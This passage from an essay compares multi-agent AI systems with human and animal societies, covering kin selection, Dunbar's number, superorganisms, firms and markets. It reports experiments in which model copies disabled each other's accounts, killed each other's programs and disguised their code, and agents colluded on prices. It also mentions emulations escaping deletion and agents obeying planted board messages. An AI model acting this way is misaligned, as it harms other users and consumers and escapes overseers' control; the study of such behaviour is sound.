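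Hamilton's rule describes what natural selection favours over generations. Applied to copies of one model, which look like the extreme case of relatedness (r = 1), it would favour helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. But helping a copy does not itself cause more copies to exist, because the company that runs the model decides how many there are.

Training could produce a similar willingness to help. Suppose a developer rewards every member of a team for the team's total score. A member that gives up one point so that two teammates can each gain one raises the total and therefore its own reward, so training will reinforce the sacrifice. Agents built on different models would learn the same behavior from such rewards, so the cause would be the shared reward rather than shared code.

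Sharing code also doesn't give two agents a common interest. Suppose two copies negotiate over a used car, one for the buyer and one for the seller. Each £100 off the price saves the buyer £100 and costs the seller £100. If each copy does its job, it cares a great deal about the price, whereas with a relatedness of r = 1 the gain and loss would cancel out and neither copy would care. Whether the agents share an interest depends on how much each values the other's goal, and here neither values it at all, even though their model weights are identical.

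In each test, Anthropic gave three copies of one model opposed goals. The copies shared a server, and each had instructions to rewrite a program there in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

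In 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Copies that made peace had typically realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Some left apologies and asked for a human to intervene. Relatedness cannot explain this difference between models, because the agents in every run were copies of each other.

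According to Anthropic, copies playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same time. They chose alike, as some philosophers expect, but did not use their similarity to cooperate.

### The limit of about 150

Robin Dunbar noticed in the early 1990s that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. He extended this trend to the human brain and estimated that people can maintain about 150 stable relationships. Surveys seem to support this estimate. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists studies of people's networks, from Christmas card lists to Facebook friends. The average network size in these studies ranges from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154.

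Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the extrapolation from primate brains with larger sets of data. One statistical method put the average human group at between 69 and 109 people, with 95% intervals stretching from 4 to 520. Another put it at between 16 and 42, with intervals stretching from 2 to 336. They conclude that it is futile to specify any one number, and note that the Swedish tax authority had reorganised its offices to stay within 150. The surveys, such as those of Christmas card lists, do not use this extrapolation, so the criticism does not apply to them. But their averages, from 78 to 250, look more like a typical range than a fixed limit.

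*Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* says that time, memory, motivation and cognitive ability restrict human relationships. None of these works the same way for agents. An agent can store notes on a million others, but can read only some of them at once. Its operator can start more copies if it runs out of time, and its interest in others depends on its training and instructions. Agents may well have a limit, but there is no reason to expect it to be near the 150 proposed for humans. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) assumes that machine societies have such limits, but says that nobody yet knows what they are.

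The closest measurement of ties comes from *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026), which counted the trust links between 626 agents on a network called the Pilot Protocol. The agents had an average of 6.3 links. The most common number was 3, and only three agents had more than 25. The paper places the agents in the innermost of Dunbar's layers of increasingly distant contacts, which contains three to five people, although the average of 6.3 is outside that range. A more serious problem is that 64% of the agents had a trust link with themselves, possibly because a set-up script created links automatically. An agent does not have to maintain such links as it would a relationship, and a low average does not show that the agents had reached a limit.

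De Marzo and colleagues found that the largest group in which a model's agents could agree on a label grew roughly exponentially with the model's score on a general knowledge test. Using Dunbar's number as the human limit, they found that humans fell close to the same curve. But Dunbar's number estimates how many stable relationships a person can maintain, and agents can agree on a label without forming relationships.

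*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares people and models playing the same game. Each player picks a number, and the group tries to make the total match a hidden target, with feedback only about the group as a whole. Larger groups did worse, and the decline was often steeper for the models. Suppose ten players learn that their total is 3 too low. If each adds 1, they overshoot by 7, but if only three do, they hit the target. Some people kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. More people did this in larger groups, but no model did it in any game.

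*Silo-Bench* (2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents that had to exchange information to solve problems. The models largely failed to coordinate in teams of 50 or more, though each set-up ran only once. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that reached the finished program fell steeply as the swarm grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this drop mainly by keeping to their own files, while Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most changes accepted. Agents' limits can therefore change from one model to the next.

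### Colonies, firms and markets

Human tribes are not the only possible comparison. Because copies are so alike, an ant colony might seem a better one. Kesebir (2019), in *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, lists five properties of superorganisms, groups so integrated that they act like a single organism. The table applies them to a typical ant colony, a firm and the agents of July 2026:

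| Property | Ant colony | Firm | July agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication that integrates members | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the board |
| Ways to act as one | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Little inherited variation | Usually | No | Yes, about 95% ran on one model |
| A common fate | Yes | Partly | No, each had its own task |
| Ways to settle conflicts in the group's favour | Yes | Partly | Vetoes and requests, but no penalties |

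The July agents were similar to one another, as ants are, but they did not share a common fate. Most worker ants leave few or no offspring, so their genes survive mainly through the colony. An agent, however, could pass its test while the rest of the group failed.

Ants suggest one specific risk for networked machines. They respond to chemical signals without checking who left them, and some beetles get ants to feed them by imitating those signals. Agents that treat any message on a shared board as an instruction would be vulnerable to the same deception.

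Firms depend less on likeness and more on structure. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* gives a simple reason why flat groups stop growing. A group of N members produces μN^β, but the cost of keeping every pair in touch grows roughly with the square of N. Its net output is

μN^β − λN²,

where μ measures productivity, λ measures the cost of communication, and β describes how output grows with size. If β = 1, the best size is μ/(2λ). With μ = 1 and λ = 0.01, a group of 50 does best, and a group of 100 spends everything it produces on communication. If communication becomes ten times cheaper, the best size rises to 500. Machines that exchange messages cheaply could therefore sustain larger flat groups than people, although reading messages still uses up their computing budgets.

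A hierarchy reduces the number of communication links a group needs. A thousand workers form 499,500 possible pairs, but if every ten workers report to a lead, every ten leads to a manager and the ten managers to a director, only 1,110 links are necessary. Still, appointing a boss may not be enough. Anthropic made one agent the chief executive in some of its game-building swarms and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference. Human managers can promote or dismiss people, whose careers depend on it, while agents that stop after twelve hours have no career to protect.

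Markets can coordinate strangers who share neither aims nor a boss. In a simple model of price competition, sellers with the same costs undercut each other until they make almost no profit. Anthropic gave groups of three to eight agents identical costs and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Human sellers also collude, but in laboratory markets without communication, groups of four or more seldom keep prices high. Economists may therefore overestimate how well competition between many sellers will hold down prices when the sellers are copies of one another.

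### Clans of copied minds

Before language models existed, Shulman and the economist Robin Hanson worked out what a society of copied emulations, detailed software models of particular human brains, might look like. Shulman argued that emulations would form superorganisms, groups whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

His argument begins with productivity. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. An emulation that feared deletion would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept it. The superorganism could also test a saved copy's loyalty thoroughly, then replace each working copy with a fresh one before its values changed. Competition from cheap copies would push wages down to the cost of the hardware, at which point even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid all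 the others for computers.

Shulman did not think this required strange new minds. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about each other.

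Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain and less useful than Shulman thought. Teams and firms enforce a good deal of loyalty, nations much less, and the world hardly any. Copies that adapt to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them again. If every copy started from the same saved version, the group would lose those specialised skills. Most of the gains Shulman described could come from property rights, contracts and trade. For example, a copy could agree before it started that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computing.

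Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society organised in this looser way. All the copies of one person form a clan, whose members trust each other more than they trust outsiders but still work and trade with other clans.

Today's agents support parts of both views. Shulman argued that copies would accept deletion, and this has turned out to be routine, since subagents normally stop when their task is done. But Anthropic's older swarms support Hanson's point that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Their members all had the same instructions to build a game, yet much of their work never became part of it. The copies that fought over a server are weaker evidence against Shulman. His loyal copies would come from saved states that include an agent's aims as well as its weights, whereas copies sold to different customers share only the weights.

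### A route that neither ants nor tribes took

The blogger Policy Tensor (2026) argues in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* that the July agents achieved mass cooperation differently from both insects and people. Insect colonies came from natural selection, which could not act on the agents because they did not reproduce. Humans began with existing structures between the individual and society, and had to absorb or suppress these to form tribes, classes and states. The agents, by contrast, were nearly identical, lived in a "flat world" with almost no structure, and had to build structure directly.

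Policy Tensor thinks identical agents ended up with different roles because they accumulated a history, in which work that some agents had finished shaped what later ones could do. The essay calls the result a "Big Man polity". Anthropologists use "big man" for a leader, classically in Melanesia, who holds no office and must keep followers through persuasion and favours.

The point about insects is right for the few days the group lasted but less so for the training beforehand, which also strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds. Policy Tensor asserts that the agents were not trained to put the group before themselves, but this is unconfirmed because METR's investigation did not cover how their behaviour arose during training.

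The agents' world also had more structure than the essay suggests. The organiser had a much larger computing budget than the founder, and every agent had learned from human text what it means to delegate, recruit and veto. The agents were more like settlers founding a town on empty land than like an anthill or an early tribe, because settlers have no local institutions but already know what a mayor is. Such prior knowledge would explain how the agents organised themselves within hours and why their arrangements looked so familiar.

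### Whether the models are members at all

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject the comparison with human societies because they think it is a mistake to see large models primarily as intelligent agents. In their view, the models are a technology that lets people use information others have accumulated, as writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies do. If so, asking whether models will form a society is a little like asking whether the books in a library will. Farrell and his co-author Cosma Shalizi restate the view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to think of models as self-motivated agents in the making.

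This explains much of what happened on Moltbook, where agents recombined human talk about religion and government but barely influenced each other. Christian's essay supports this view, arguing that the most powerful thinking machine is the network of billions of human brains, which computers have extended.

The view is less convincing for agents, which, unlike libraries, can lock each other out of servers. Farrell and colleagues could answer that a bureaucracy also acts. It can refuse someone a pension even though no official wants to, and nobody concludes that its forms and filing cabinets are members of society. By this reasoning, the July attack was a failure of a human institution, OpenAI, and of the technology it was running.

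That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it leaves out part of the explanation. In the naming game, populations of the same model sometimes settled on different letters, a difference their shared training cannot explain. Researchers can study how such differences arise without deciding whether agents have motives. Bülbül similarly sees Farrell and colleagues' warning as useful to a sociology of agents because it keeps attention on measurable patterns.

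### What analogy can forecast

Analogies between human and machine societies are most reliable when a finding depends on how group members interact rather than on what they are like. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and overlook facts that only one member has. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic, which applies to machines as well as people. If each of four members independently has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know has a 94% chance of coming up, while a fact only one of them knows has a 50% chance.

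Anthropic found the same weakness in groups of four agents. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. When the facts were spread across the group, groups running on most models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, while groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time. Research on human groups predicted the direction of the effect, but could not have predicted its size or how much it would vary between models.

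Some forecasts based on human societies are safe but uninformative. In any large machine network, a few members will probably do most of the posting, and short chains of contacts will probably link members to one another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found both patterns in Moltbook's first three and a half days, with an average of 2.91 steps between agents. It notes that such patterns can arise in networks generally, so they are not evidence of anything like human society.

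It is riskier to assume that a machine society with one human trait also has the traits that accompany it in humans. In human networks, close-knit clusters usually go together with mutual exchange, because friends answer each other and introduce their friends. *Structural Divergence* found strong clusters on Moltbook but much less mutual exchange, so it would have been wrong to infer friendships from the clusters. Similarly, machines that have scripture may not make sacrifices, and machines that have a chain of command may not obey it.

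Human text helps predict what agents will write. The next machine religion will probably have prophets and a creation story, and the next machine government will probably have a constitution. These forecasts are little help in predicting what the agents will do, and they may fail when a developer changes the training, as happened with Claude's blissful conversations.

Analogy with human societies is almost no help in predicting dates or quantities for societies of agents. Human institutions took centuries to develop partly because people had to be born, grow up and meet. The estimate that a person can maintain about 150 stable relationships is based on the size of the human brain, which agents do not have.

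For most other questions, analogy with human societies can suggest what to test. Researchers cannot remove death or kinship from a human society, but they can give one population of agents a feature and withhold it from another. For example, human experience of reputation suggests that the copies fighting over a server would make peace sooner if each could see how the others had behaved in earlier disputes. Adding a shared record of those disputes to Anthropic's experiment would be enough to test this.
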